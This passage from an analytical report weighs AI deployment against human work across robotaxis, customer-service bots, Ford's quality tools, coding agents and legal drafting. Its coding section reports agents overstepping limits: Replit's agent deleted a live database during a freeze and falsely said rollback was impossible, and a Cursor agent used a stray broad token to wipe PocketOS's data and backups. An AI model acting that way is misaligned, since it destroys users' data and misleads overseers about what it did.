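Waymo cars had earlier hit gates and chains, which led to a recall of 1,212 vehicles in 2025. *Waymo recalls more than 1,200 automated vehicles after minor crashes* (Los Angeles Times, 2025) reports that, according to NHTSA, some of the crashes under investigation involved clearly visible objects that a competent driver would be expected to avoid. Several of the later failures are odder, and better cameras would not have prevented them, because the car detected what mattered and at first responded correctly. It stopped for the bus, slowed for the water or obeyed the officer, but then put one aim, such as not blocking a bus, ahead of one that should have taken priority.

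Human drivers also break these rules, as the five who passed the bus in Austin did, but probably for other reasons. Someone who drives past a stop arm is usually impatient or not looking. No learner would think it considerate to drive past a school bus while children are getting off.

A fleet meets all these scenes often, even though each is rare on any one journey. Waymo said in May that its cars pass through construction zones more than 10,000 times a day. Even if they mishandled only one in 100,000, they would fail about once every ten days.

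The failures are also correlated, since every car runs similar software. Of the 13 construction-zone entries that Waymo reported in April and May, 12 happened on two days. But shared software also makes failures quick to fix. Once Waymo had a correction for the bus fault, it updated the whole fleet in 12 days, and the flood restrictions took effect on the day of the incident. Nobody could retrain a city's taxi drivers that quickly or be sure that they all remembered the lesson.

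Sending out a correction is much quicker than finding out whether it works. Suppose a fault shows up at one freeway closure in 1,000. By the rule of three, the updated cars would have to pass about 3,000 such closures without an error before anyone could be confident that the rate had fallen. Simulated closures can help, but only if they resemble the ones real crews set up. Freeway driving first resumed nine days after the first update, which was probably too soon to have learned much from the road, and the November incidents suggest that the other tests missed something.

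### Whether to deploy now

The strongest argument for robotaxis is the harm caused by the human drivers they would replace. Americans drove 3.2 trillion miles in 2022, which at one fatal crash per 100 million miles implies about 32,000 fatal crashes. Waymo estimates that at its current mileage it prevents one crash involving serious injury or death every eight days, or about 45 a year. It also cites a modelling study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which found that releasing cars when they are only slightly safer than people would prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones.

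The break-even rule from the first section supports the same conclusion. On surface streets, Waymo has a lower rate of injury crashes than human drivers, and a smaller share of its injury crashes are serious (3 in 183, against 58 in 1,024 for human drivers). If those figures are right, delaying robotaxis results in injuries that they would have prevented.

One objection is that a robotaxi may injure someone whom no human driver would have hit, and it is little comfort to that person that the total fell. This objection seems weak for pedestrians and cyclists, because the figures show large reductions for both. It is stronger for people working behind cones on a freeway, who face a hazard that Waymo's comparison doesn't cover and get no benefit from the ride.

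The evidence on deaths is also incomplete, which is a reason for caution, though not a strong one on city streets. Waymo's cars have few serious crashes, and those would have to be unusually deadly for the cars to kill as often as human drivers do.

Public tolerance may matter more than either objection. Crashes involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the fleet grew, even though the company's crash rate per mile is falling, according to the Los Angeles Times article *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). Residents see the number of crashes, and videos of the strangest ones, but not the rate. If a bad crash ends a service, the injuries that service would have prevented will happen, so even someone who cares only about the total number of injuries has a reason to be careful. A car from Cruise, an earlier rival, seriously injured a pedestrian in 2023, and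 Cruise no longer runs robotaxis.

Waymo's record does not show that other companies' software is safe either. Tesla also claims that its technology is safer than human drivers. Before Tesla launched the Cybercab, its purpose-built robotaxi, NHTSA was already investigating four crashes involving the company's autonomous driving technology, one of which killed a pedestrian. The agency opened an investigation into the Cybercab one day after the launch in Austin. An investigation is not a finding of fault, but the Cybercab has not been in service long enough to have a meaningful record of rare crashes. To support its claim, Tesla would need data from its own miles and a benchmark built as carefully as Waymo's.

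Regulators can limit where and when driverless cars operate without banning them entirely. California let Waymo keep driving on city streets, where the evidence is good, but closed its freeways, where the company has driven few miles and the same fault had returned. The Austin school district similarly asked Waymo to keep its cars away at certain hours. Such restrictions give up little of the measured benefit, and they seem better than accepting a specific fault because the average crash rate is low. They do cost the operator money. According to Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, Waymo offered freeway rides in only five of its 15 metropolitan areas, but those five include its largest markets.

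### Drivers and remote staff

Waymo's cars cover more than 4 million miles a week. If a full-time taxi driver covers 1,000 miles a week, that is the work of about 4,000 drivers. The number of jobs lost could be well below that, since some passengers would otherwise have driven themselves, taken a bus or stayed at home. The number will grow if the fleet does. A good safety record puts drivers' jobs at greater risk, because it removes the main reason for keeping a person at the wheel.

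Human drivers regain some work when robotaxis fail. Without freeways, a robotaxi ride across a large city can be slower and more expensive than one with Uber or Lyft, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. Drivers who take people to the airport or between suburbs therefore keep an advantage while the pause lasts. Waymo also still employs specialists to sit behind the wheel during freeway tests.

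Remote assistance is the other human job that remains. Agents advise a car when it encounters something unusual, while the car's software keeps driving. Waymo's June correction for construction zones gave remote staff a larger role when a car enters one, so at least one software fault created more work for people. The agents' mistakes, such as the wrong answer about the school bus in Austin, also count towards the service's failure rate.

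## Customer service and factory quality: employers who went back to people

A wrong answer from a call centre usually costs little and is easy to correct, so the break-even rule from the first section should favour automating customer service. Yet some employers that tried it kept or hired more people than they had planned. News reports often group them with Ford, which had trouble with its automated systems for checking car quality. These reports tend to omit that Ford and Klarna, one of the customer service employers, still use the AI, and that Klarna's does more work than before.

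### Commonwealth Bank's voice bot

In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank, Australia's largest, told the Finance Sector Union that it would cut 90 jobs. According to American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure*, 45 of them were on its customer enquiries line, where a new voice bot was sorting incoming calls. Digital Watch's *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after union pressure* reports that the bank said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week.

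Staff told the Finance Sector Union that calls were in fact rising. The union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong* describes managers offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones. The union says it took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal, because the bank refused to be open about call volumes.

The bank reversed the 45 cuts on 21 August. It told Information Age that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations", and it apologised to the workers. They could stay, move to another job in the bank or leave with a payment. The union said managers admitted they hadn't properly considered that the increase in calls would last for months.

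Both accounts could be true if the bot took 2,000 simple calls a week while the total rose by more than that for other reasons. Thubron writes in *More companies are rehiring workers they replaced with AI* that the bot caused the rise by doing the job worse than people, but neither the bank's statement nor the union's account supports this.

Even if the bank's figure was right, it seems too small to justify the cuts. At ten minutes a call, 2,000 calls are 333 hours of work, or about nine full-time jobs. To fill 45 jobs, each call would have to take about 50 minutes. The bank may have expected other savings, but it didn't explain them publicly.

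### Klarna kept its assistant

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in instalments, introduced an AI assistant with OpenAI in early 2024. Klarna said the assistant handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, about two thirds of the company's customer chats, according to Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support*. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told shareholders the assistant was doing the work of 700 employees. According to Finextra, Klarna's workforce had shrunk from 5,000 to 3,800 in a year because the company did not replace people who left, and Siemiatkowski hoped to reduce it to 2,000.

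These figures suggest the assistant was mostly answering quick questions. If 700 people working 160 hours a month handled 2.3 million conversations, they could spend only about three minutes on each. Agents can run several chats at once, so some conversations may have lasted longer, but there wasn't much time for complicated disputes.

In May 2025 Siemiatkowski said that Klarna had given too much weight to cost and that the result was "lower quality", according to Fortune (2025). The company started recruiting customer service staff who could work from home and choose their hours. PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* says Siemiatkowski hoped they would eventually replace "the few thousand human agents" to whom Klarna outsourced work. The recruits would therefore take over from other people rather than from the AI assistant, though many reports treated the hiring as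 a retreat from AI. In other parts of the company, Klarna still wasn't replacing employees who left.

By early 2026 Klarna estimated that its AI assistant was doing the work of more than 850 full-time agents. In June, Miller (2026) described a service that combined AI and human agents in *Klarna's AI-Driven Customer Service Strategy Faces Challenges*. A Klarna spokesperson had earlier said that AI "solves the easy stuff" while people handle the rest, according to 10minhotel's *Klarna changes its AI tune and again recruits humans for customer service*. This division of labour looks likely to last, though Klarna's figures measure the amount of work the assistant does rather than its accuracy.

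### Why a 94% resolution rate misleads

IBM similarly divides questions from its own staff between AI and people. Its AskHR assistant resolves 94% of routine personnel queries, according to International Business Times UK's *AI Layoffs Backfire as 32% of Bosses Rehire Roles*, and people handle the other 6%, which include cases that call for ethical judgement. The 94% figure presumably excludes queries that IBM doesn't class as routine.

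An employer deciding how many staff to keep needs to know how many hours the unresolved cases take, which a resolution rate doesn't measure. Suppose an office gets 10,000 queries a month. The easy 94% take a person five minutes each, or 783 hours in total, and the hard 6% take an hour each, or 600 hours. An assistant that handles every easy query therefore removes only 57% of the work. If the employer cuts staff hours by 94%, 83 hours are left for 600 hours of hard cases, and the backlog grows by 517 cases a month.

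The employer may hardly notice this delay, because it mostly affects the customers who are waiting. Someone with an unusual problem may have to explain it to a bot, then wait for one of the few remaining staff and explain it again. Some will give up. If the company counts a conversation as resolved whenever the customer stops replying, each person who gives up raises its resolution rate.

Automating the easy cases also takes away work that beginners learn from. IBM plans to triple entry-level hiring in the United States in 2026, and its head of personnel, Nickle LaMoreaux, said that otherwise there would be "no pipeline" of experienced staff in a few years. IBM is hiring these people to have experienced staff later and has kept AskHR, although news reports list it among the companies that reversed their automation.

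### The refund that Air Canada's chatbot promised

A confident wrong answer can also count as a resolved query, since the customer goes away satisfied. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022, and the same day Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that someone who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that said the airline did not accept applications after travel.

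Moffatt booked flights from Vancouver to Toronto and back, applied for the refund within a week and didn't get it. An Air Canada representative later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. Moffatt took the case to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, a small-claims body, which decided it in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024).

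Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot told people. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", since the chatbot was part of the airline's website. It held that Air Canada had negligently misrepresented its policy by failing to take reasonable care to ensure the chatbot was accurate. It also found that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the chatbot's answer and didn't have to check it against another part of the site.

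The tribunal awarded C$650.88 in damages, which came to C$812.02 with interest and fees. People make mistakes in this kind of work too. The fares, taxes and charges the tribunal lists imply damages of C$670.88, so it seems to have awarded C$20 too little.

The sum is trivial for an airline, and most passengers would not spend 15 months pursuing it. If one misled passenger in 20 did and won the same amount, the airline would pay on average about C$41 for each wrong answer, plus staff time, while each passenger lost about C$650.

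The case shows how long a chatbot's error can go undetected. Air Canada seems to have learned of this one only when Moffatt sent a screenshot, almost three months after the conversation. The case isn't evidence of how well today's chatbots perform, because the airline didn't tell the tribunal what kind of system it was using.

### What Ford's engineers knew

Ford's quality problems were far more expensive. In June 2026 the company said that over three years it had hired or promoted 350 veteran engineers, after automated quality systems fell short of its expectations. Headlines such as The Next Web's *Ford had to rehire 350 engineers* (2026) suggested that Ford had replaced these engineers with AI and then taken them back.

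Ford did not say that. It told the car website Motor1 that it had added the specialists "through internal promotions or new talent", Rosenholtz reports in *Ford Brings Back Veteran Engineers After AI Falls Short*. Many were former employees and others came from suppliers, according to SupplyChainBrain's *Ford’s AI Hiccups Lead Carmaker to Rehire ‘Gray Beard’ Engineers*. Ford has shed about 5,300 salaried jobs since 2020, but Charles Poon, its vice president of vehicle hardware engineering, was vague about why the experienced engineers had left.

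Poon said Ford had wrongly assumed that it could get a high-quality car by giving AI tools its design requirements. Requirements list what a part must do, but they often leave out what engineers learned from earlier failures. For example, an engineer might remember that a certain hose connection came loose after three winters but never have written it down. Experienced people left Ford before passing on such knowledge, so it was missing from the AI's training data, and the tools could not flag those problems.

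The veterans now run compulsory weekly design reviews, train younger engineers and reprogram the AI tools. Ford still uses automated inspection. *Ford on why it hired 350 ‘gray beard’ engineers* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes more than 1,000 cameras across 33 plants that check things like hose and electrical connections. These checks are a much narrower task than judging whether a design will last. When the system finds a fault, it alerts a worker, who can correct it before the part moves down the line.

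A design flaw is expensive because it affects every car of that design and may take years to appear. Recalls were costing Ford $4.8 billion a year by mid-2024, according to Rogelberg. In 2025 the company expected to spend $570 million on nearly 700,000 recalled crossovers, or about $800 a vehicle. If the 350 engineers cost $250,000 each a year, or about $88 million in total, they would pay for themselves by preventing less than 2% of the annual recall costs reported in 2024.

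We don't know how much of the recall bill came from relying on AI, because Ford hasn't separated AI from other causes. The evidence that the engineers have fixed the problem is mixed. Ford rose from tenth to first among mainstream brands in JD Power's survey of new-car quality, which covers only the first 90 days of ownership, and its chief executive, Jim Farley, says lower warranty and recall costs are saving hundreds of millions of dollars. But by late June Ford had issued 51 recalls in 2026, covering more than 11 million vehicles, and it still expected at least $1 billion in warranty and materials costs for the year.

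Ford's chief operating officer, Kumar Galhotra, describes recalls as a lagging indicator. That's reasonable, since many recalls involve cars designed years ago, but it also means Ford will have to wait years to learn whether its newer designs are better. Even if they are, the engineers may not deserve all the credit, because Ford also put engineering, manufacturing, supply and quality under one leader in 2023.

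### What the rehiring surveys measured

Several surveys seem to show that these cases are part of a broad reversal. News reports most often repeat a figure of 32%, from the staffing firm Robert Half, but sources differ on what it is a share of. Robert Half's *The AI hiring paradox* says "3 in 10 employers" eliminated positions after adopting AI and later restored them, which sounds like a share of all employers. UA.News' *19.1% of US workers asked to return after AI replacement* describes the figure as a share of hiring managers whose companies had cut positions because of AI.

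The second reading seems more likely, because Robert Half's similar survey in Canada found that 34% of managers *who had eliminated positions* later restored them, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *'AI correction hires' on the rise as Canadian employers reverse course*. If the American figure has the same base, about two thirds of the managers whose companies cut jobs did not report a reversal. Not every reversal was due to a failure of the AI. In Canada, 38% of managers said they restored jobs partly because business had grown, and the same share said the AI needed more human checking than they had expected.

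A second 32% comes from Orgvue, which sells workforce-planning software. For Orgvue's *New research exposes the complexity of deploying AI systems in the workforce* (2026), a research firm surveyed 300 American personnel managers in September 2025. The 32% is clearly a share of the organisations that had cut jobs in the hope of saving money with AI, but the release doesn't include the number of those organisations. In an earlier Orgvue survey of 1,000 executives, 39% had cut jobs because of AI, according to HRTech Cube's *55% Regret Layoffs Tied to AI Adoption, Survey Finds*. If the same proportion applied to the newer survey, the 32% would be based on about 117 managers, and the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 24% to 40%.

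In a survey of employed adults in June and July 2026, 19.1% of the 1,029 American respondents said that AI had replaced them and that their employer had later asked them to return. SHL, which sells tests for assessing workers, commissioned the survey, according to *Rehired by the Machine That Fired You* (SmarterArticles, 2026).

The 19.1% figure can't be right if it means lost jobs, because about 160 million Americans are in work and 19.1% of them would be some 30 million people. Employers announced only 121,401 job cuts that they blamed on AI in the first ten months of 2026. Many cuts go unannounced, but not 30 million. Gallup also found that only 1% of laid-off workers named AI as the main reason. Perhaps some of SHL's respondents were thinking of a change in their duties.

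All three firms benefit from these results. Robert Half earns money when employers hire, and its *AI in recruiting* places the survey findings next to a pitch for its services. Orgvue blames employers' mistakes on a lack of "workforce intelligence", which its software is meant to supply. SHL's Lucy Beaumont says that employers automate jobs before assessing what their people can do, and SHL sells such assessments. These interests are a reason to want evidence from sources with less to gain, though they don't show that the figures are false.

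Employment records are better evidence than managers' memories. Axios' *"Boomerang" hires suggest AI layoffs aren't sticking* (2025) reports that Visier, another workforce software company, examined data on 2.4 million employees and found that about 5.3% of people laid off for any reason later returned to the same employer. The rate had risen recently but had been fairly stable since 2018. It doesn't count jobs that employers refilled with someone new, so it doesn't contradict the surveys. It suggests that few workers who lose a job to AI can expect to get it back.

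### Cuts that have lasted

Other evidence suggests that many of the cuts have lasted. In McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts*, 14% of respondents in 2026 said AI had reduced their organisation's workforce over the past year. That is less than half the 32% who had expected reductions a year earlier, but 39% expected cuts in the next year. S&P Global found that AI's net effect on employment worldwide had turned negative over the past year, after being neutral or slightly positive in its previous report. Oracle is cutting 21,000 jobs and says AI is part of the reason, according to Thubron.

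Some employers may be blaming AI for cuts they would have made anyway. In Orgvue's survey, 43% of organisations gave economic conditions as the main reason for redundancies. A cut made for that reason can last even if AI does none of the departed workers' tasks.

A lasting job cut also doesn't prove that the service is as good as before. Ford had a strong reason to correct its mistake, because it pays for its own recalls. A company whose chatbot leaves customers waiting or gives them wrong information may save more in wages than it loses in refunds and sales, and so have no reason to hire anyone back.

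## Software developers: fast code, deleted databases and too little review

Programming was one of the first office jobs in which companies let AI agents do much of the work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which over 70% of developers said they used AI every day. One reason for the early adoption is that code has a regular structure and there is plenty of it to train on, as *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) points out. Another is that mistakes in code usually do little harm.

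A programmer can run a test that checks within seconds whether a program does what it should. Version-control software such as Git records each set of changes as a "commit", which the team can reverse. Programmers tend to work on a separate branch of the code and then submit a "pull request" so that colleagues can inspect the changes before they go into the main version. If an AI agent writes nonsense on a branch, the team loses some computing time and a few minutes of a reviewer's attention.

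These protections cover the code itself, but much less of what the code acts on. Git can't restore customer records that a program deleted, because those sit in a database outside the version history. An agent with a password or an access token can change a live system directly, without a pull request. If a fault reaches a running service, reverting the code doesn't recover the time customers have already lost.

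### Replit's agent and the code freeze

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was testing an agent from Replit, which lets people build programs by describing them in ordinary language. He had put the project under a "code and action freeze", meaning nothing in the live system should change. The agent also had instructions to show all proposed changes before making them, according to SFist (2025). It deleted the live database anyway. Fortune (2025) reports that the database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

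When Lemkin asked what had happened, the agent replied that it had run commands without permission and "panicked" when its queries came back empty. It also rated the damage 95 out of 100 on a scale of data catastrophes, according to Tom's Hardware. These replies are weak evidence about the cause, though many reports treated them as a confession. A language model asked for an explanation will produce a plausible one, whether or not it matches what led to the deletion.

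At least one of the agent's replies was false. It told Lemkin that he could not roll back the database because the agent had destroyed every version. He later found that the rollback did work, as he wrote in a post that LatestLY reproduces, and he recovered the data. Some coverage, including California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It*, still said that no rollback was possible. If Lemkin had believed the agent, he might have given up on recoverable data. He told Fortune that, knowing what he knows now, he would have challenged the claim.

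Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, offered a refund and said such a deletion "should never be possible". The company began automatically separating development databases from live ones, improved its rollback system and started work on a mode in which the agent can only plan. The separation is probably the most useful change, because it works even if the agent ignores its instructions, as it did during the freeze. Rabanser and colleagues cite the case as one of several in which an agent failed in use after its developers had judged it capable in internal assessments.

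### A token that could delete a company's data

PocketOS makes software for running car rental businesses. On 24 April 2026, an agent in the code editor Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was working on PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. The agent used a token with broad permissions to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data, according to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page. The volume held both the live database and its backups. The deletion took nine seconds and caused a 30-hour outage, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*.

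Jeremy Crane, the founder of PocketOS, blamed the systems around the model more than the model itself. In TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, he objected that one command could delete a volume and its backups without confirmation, and that tokens with broad permissions let the agent cross from one environment into another.

Railway's account, which Abdelwahab wrote for the company's blog, matches much of this. The agent had found a long-lived token on disk and sent its command through an old part of Railway's API, the interface programs use to send the company instructions. People who deleted a volume from Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but the API deleted it immediately. Abdelwahab explains that automated scripts had always relied on the API to carry out their commands. This design is sensible for scripts, because a person decided in advance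 which commands each one would send, but an agent can put together a command that nobody planned.

The outage disrupted the businesses of PocketOS's customers too, and PocketOS had started rebuilding what it could by hand before Railway recovered all the data. Deletions through Railway's API now also take 48 hours to become final.

### Amazon's dispute over the cause

Amazon has argued publicly that its people, not its AI, caused a similar failure. In December 2025, engineers at its cloud business let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, change a system that customers use. According to The Standard, the Financial Times reported in February 2026 that Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", interrupting the system for 13 hours. The Decoder reports that employees also told the Financial Times about a second incident, involving another Amazon tool.

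Amazon replied that "misconfigured access controls" caused the December interruption. It said the interruption affected only a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customers had asked about it. Hart (2026) writes in *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent’s mistake* that Kiro normally needs two people to approve its changes, but that it had its operator's permissions, which were wider than anyone expected.

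Amazon added that the same thing could have happened with any tool, or by hand. Gizmodo agreed that a person could have made the error, but noted that an AI agent made this one. The permissions explain how the mistake could do so much damage, but not why the agent made it. An engineer with the same permissions might delete a live environment once in a career. Agents may do it more often, but Amazon's statements don't include the figures needed to estimate the difference.

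A similar argument followed in March 2026, after outages at Amazon's shopping site. Fortune (2026) reported that an internal document prepared for a meeting had listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents, but that the reference was gone by the time the meeting took place. Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved AI tools, and that an engineer's error caused it and spread further than the company's systems should have allowed. Outsiders can't tell whether the edit corrected a mistake or hid an embarrassment. Amazon sells Kiro, so it has a reason to blame permissions instead, while the engineers who reportedly wanted to use other companies' tools have a reason to blame Kiro.

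### What an undo is worth

Suppose an agent saves $60 on each change it makes to a program, after subtracting the cost of the tool. The table applies the break-even rule to five mistakes, using invented dollar figures for the losses.

| Mistake | Loss | Highest extra rate that still pays |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty change, rolled back in ten minutes | $500 | 1 in 8 |
| Deletes the only copy of customer data | $3 million | 1 in 50,000 |
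| Deletes the data, but last night's backup is stored elsewhere | $60,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Deletes the data, but an engineer can undo it within 48 hours | $3,000 | 1 in 50 |
| Tries to delete the data, but lacks permission | $20 | Any rate |

Each row counts only one kind of mistake, but in practice the losses from different kinds add up. If 5% of changes need rolling back, that uses $25 of the $60, and the remaining $35 covers deleting the only copy of the data at most once in about 86,000 changes.

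No ordinary trial could establish a rate that low. By the rule of three, showing that deletions occur in fewer than one in 50,000 changes takes about 150,000 changes with no deletions. The several hundred engineers at the software company that He and colleagues studied submitted 196,212 pull requests in 28 months. At that pace the test would take about 21 months, and the company would be using a different model by then.

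Reducing the loss from a failure is much easier than reducing the failure rate. Across the last four rows, the limit on the agent's error rate goes from one in 50,000 to no limit, even if the agent is equally likely to send the wrong command in each. Replit's code freeze was meant to lower the failure rate by telling the agent what not to do. Railway's 48-hour delay gives people time to reverse a bad command, though it doesn't change how often agents send one.

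These safeguards have gaps. A backup is useful only if the agent can't delete it and somebody has checked that it can be restored. PocketOS's backups didn't help because the agent could delete them too. A 48-hour undo period is useless if nobody notices the deletion until the following week. Restricting permissions reduces the saving, since a person has to do whatever the agent may not. That seems worthwhile for deletions, which are a tiny part of most programmers' work.

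A company can also limit the loss with a staged release, in which it gives a new version to, say, 1% of customers and waits before giving it to the rest. If a fault would cost $100,000 an hour across all customers and engineers need three hours to notice it, the loss is about $3,000 instead of $300,000. But rare faults take longer to appear. If one request in 10,000 triggers the fault and the service gets 100,000 requests an hour, a full release would trigger it ten times an hour, while a 1% release would trigger it only once every ten hours. Staged release also does little to protect a database that all customers share, because a single bad command from the new version can delete everyone's records.

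### Less human review, and the same share of reversals

None of these safeguards helps much with a fault that nobody notices, such as an invoice program that rounds the wrong way. Software companies rely on tests and reviewers to catch such faults, and AI has made the reviewers' work harder.

He and colleagues studied a company that sells software to other businesses. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told the engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged each month, and gave them a year to do it. The researchers had records for 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, slightly more than double.

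AI probably caused only part of this. To estimate how much, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use AI with the change among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same in those months. Output rose by about 12% on adoption and kept rising with use, reaching 1.46 times the earlier level under the researchers' preferred method. Developers chose when to adopt AI and how much to use it, so even this figure is uncertain. The company also set no limits on spending, which made it unusually favourable for AI. In repositories created since 2022, adoption raised output by 44%, compared with a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones.

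The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times, so the company used automated review to make up the difference.

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

If these shares cover the same period as the growth in volume, about nine times as many pull requests now get no human review. AI reviewers may be good at catching some errors, but researchers have only begun to evaluate them. A reviewer built on the same model that wrote the code may also miss the same errors, much as playing against copies of itself didn't fix KataGo's weakness.

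Even so, the share of pull requests that reverse an earlier change fell slightly. The share that the company merged went from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues describe as essentially flat. They argue that reversals would have risen if lenient review had let through many more defects, so they read the figures as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. That seems right for faults that visibly break something within a few days, because a team would notice those with or without a reviewer.

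The figures are much less informative about faults that take longer to appear. A team reverses a change only after somebody discovers the problem, so the reversal rate measures detected failures, whereas the break-even rule depends on undetected ones. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 changes used to contain a serious fault, and the team found and reversed 10 of them. If 40 now contain one and the team still finds only 10, the reversal rate is 1% in both cases, but hidden faults have risen from 10 to 30. Some of them might be security holes that the team discovers only when an attacker uses them.

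A team can also leave a bad change in place and repair it with a new one. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times by the end of the study, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. He and colleagues couldn't tell whether these fixes were for old defects or for new ones in AI-written code. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature in the next week or two, but the researchers couldn't check whether the fixes touched the same files. The most worrying explanation is that AI-written code introduced the defects, which may be true, but the study doesn't show this.

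Even if the average quality of each change has stayed the same, 3.1 times as many changes bring 3.1 times as many faults. Whether the tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how much the extra changes accomplish, which the number of pull requests doesn't measure.

### More code than finished software

Releases are a better measure because a release is a version of the software people can use. Demirer and colleagues followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and matched each one who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. Tools that complete lines of code as a programmer types raised the number of commits by 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the programmer brought the increase to 140%, and adding agents that work on their own brought it to 180%.

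The increase shrinks at each later stage. With all the tools together, developers wrote about 17 times as many lines of code, submitted 2.5 times as many pull requests and worked on 1.5 times as many projects, but made only 1.3 times as many releases. The usual comparison of 180% with 30% slightly overstates the gap. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the researchers didn't calculate an effect on releases for agents that work on their own, because these can't release software directly. Comparing 140% with 30% is fairer, and the gap is still large.

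Demirer and colleagues attribute it to the work that people still do, such as reviewing changes and preparing a launch. They estimate an "elasticity of substitution" of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort at the next stage, which means that one can hardly replace the other. In the simplest version of such a model, where code and human effort start at 1 and matter equally,

*output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × effort⁻³)^(−1/3).*

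Doubling the amount of code for the same effort raises output by 21%, and unlimited free code would raise it by only 26%. These figures depend on people's part of the work staying the same, but AI review is already changing it at the company He and colleagues studied. Some of the remaining limit may come from customers. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in most of the four marketplaces they examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months after launch didn't rise.

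Neither study measures jobs. According to Eastwood, Demirer suggests that companies make teams smaller and then either move people to the later stages or keep everyone and run more teams. The second option would preserve developers' jobs if there is enough worthwhile software to build. Some developers at the cryptocurrency company Coinbase lost their jobs for refusing to use the tools, according to He and colleagues, and others may too.

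Developers also review code, so cutting their jobs because code now takes less work to produce would worsen the shortage of reviewers. At the company in the study, the load on each reviewer had already doubled. If the company dismissed a quarter of its reviewers and the agents kept producing code at the same rate, the remaining reviewers would each have about 2.7 times their original load, and the company would probably let even more changes through without human review.

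## Lawyers and consultants: invented sources in finished work

A legal citation is easier to check than a piece of code. It names the parties, the court and the page where the decision appears, so anyone with a legal database can find out in about a minute whether the case exists. Lawyers have a professional duty to check their work, yet they keep filing briefs that cite cases an AI model invented. Large consulting firms have also published reports with invented academic sources.

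### How a model invents a case

A language model writes by predicting what text is likely to come next. Case citations follow a strict pattern of two names, a volume number, a page, a court and a year, and a model can easily fill each slot with something plausible. One invented case, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, was plausible because the airline is real and passengers do sue airlines.

Models do better with famous cases because the text they learned from repeats the details many times. The risk of an invented citation is probably highest when a lawyer wants a precedent for an unusual point, since there may be no real one. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer who collects these errors, told the news agency AFP that no lawyer knows all past cases, so they can only tell whether a citation is real by checking it (The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal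 briefs* (2026)).

### From one New York case to 2,184 rulings

*Mata v. Avianca* (2023) was the first well-known case. Two New York lawyers used ChatGPT to defend an injury claim against an airline and cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the court challenged them, they submitted copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000. He also made them write to every judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion, according to Charlotin's public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*.

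The database lists rulings in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on AI-invented material, plus a few in which AI use was only alleged. By 10 October 2026 it had 2,184 entries, 1,492 of them American, according to Vaquill, a legal data company that analysed the database's downloadable data. In June it had 1,600 entries from 35 countries, including 173 from Canada, 74 from Australia and 59 from Britain.

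People representing themselves account for 885 of the American entries and lawyers for 587 (39%). The lawyers' entries rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to October. Many of these rulings were only warnings. The lawyer or client had to pay in 158 of the 587 entries, and the median payment was $3,000 and the largest $110,204. Professional sanctions appear in 116 entries. In one of the harsher rulings, a federal appeals court in June 2026 fined lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. The court said the penalty might have been lighter if they had admitted using AI and apologised.

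The rise may have stopped. Keckley (2026), in *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations*, reports that the number of cases worldwide fell in both the second and third quarters of 2026. Lawyers may be checking more carefully, but courts often rule months after a filing, so some recent errors may not be in the database yet.

We can't turn these counts into an error rate, because nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings were accurate or how many false ones went unnoticed. But AI use is widespread. Stanford researchers found signs of it in more than a third of this year's civil lawsuits in two California counties, excluding debt collection cases (KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026)). Social Science Space's *A Status Check on Hallucinated Case Law Incidents* (2026) points out that the known incidents are a tiny part of all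 litigation, and that the danger lies in the incidents courts miss.

### Tools that search real cases

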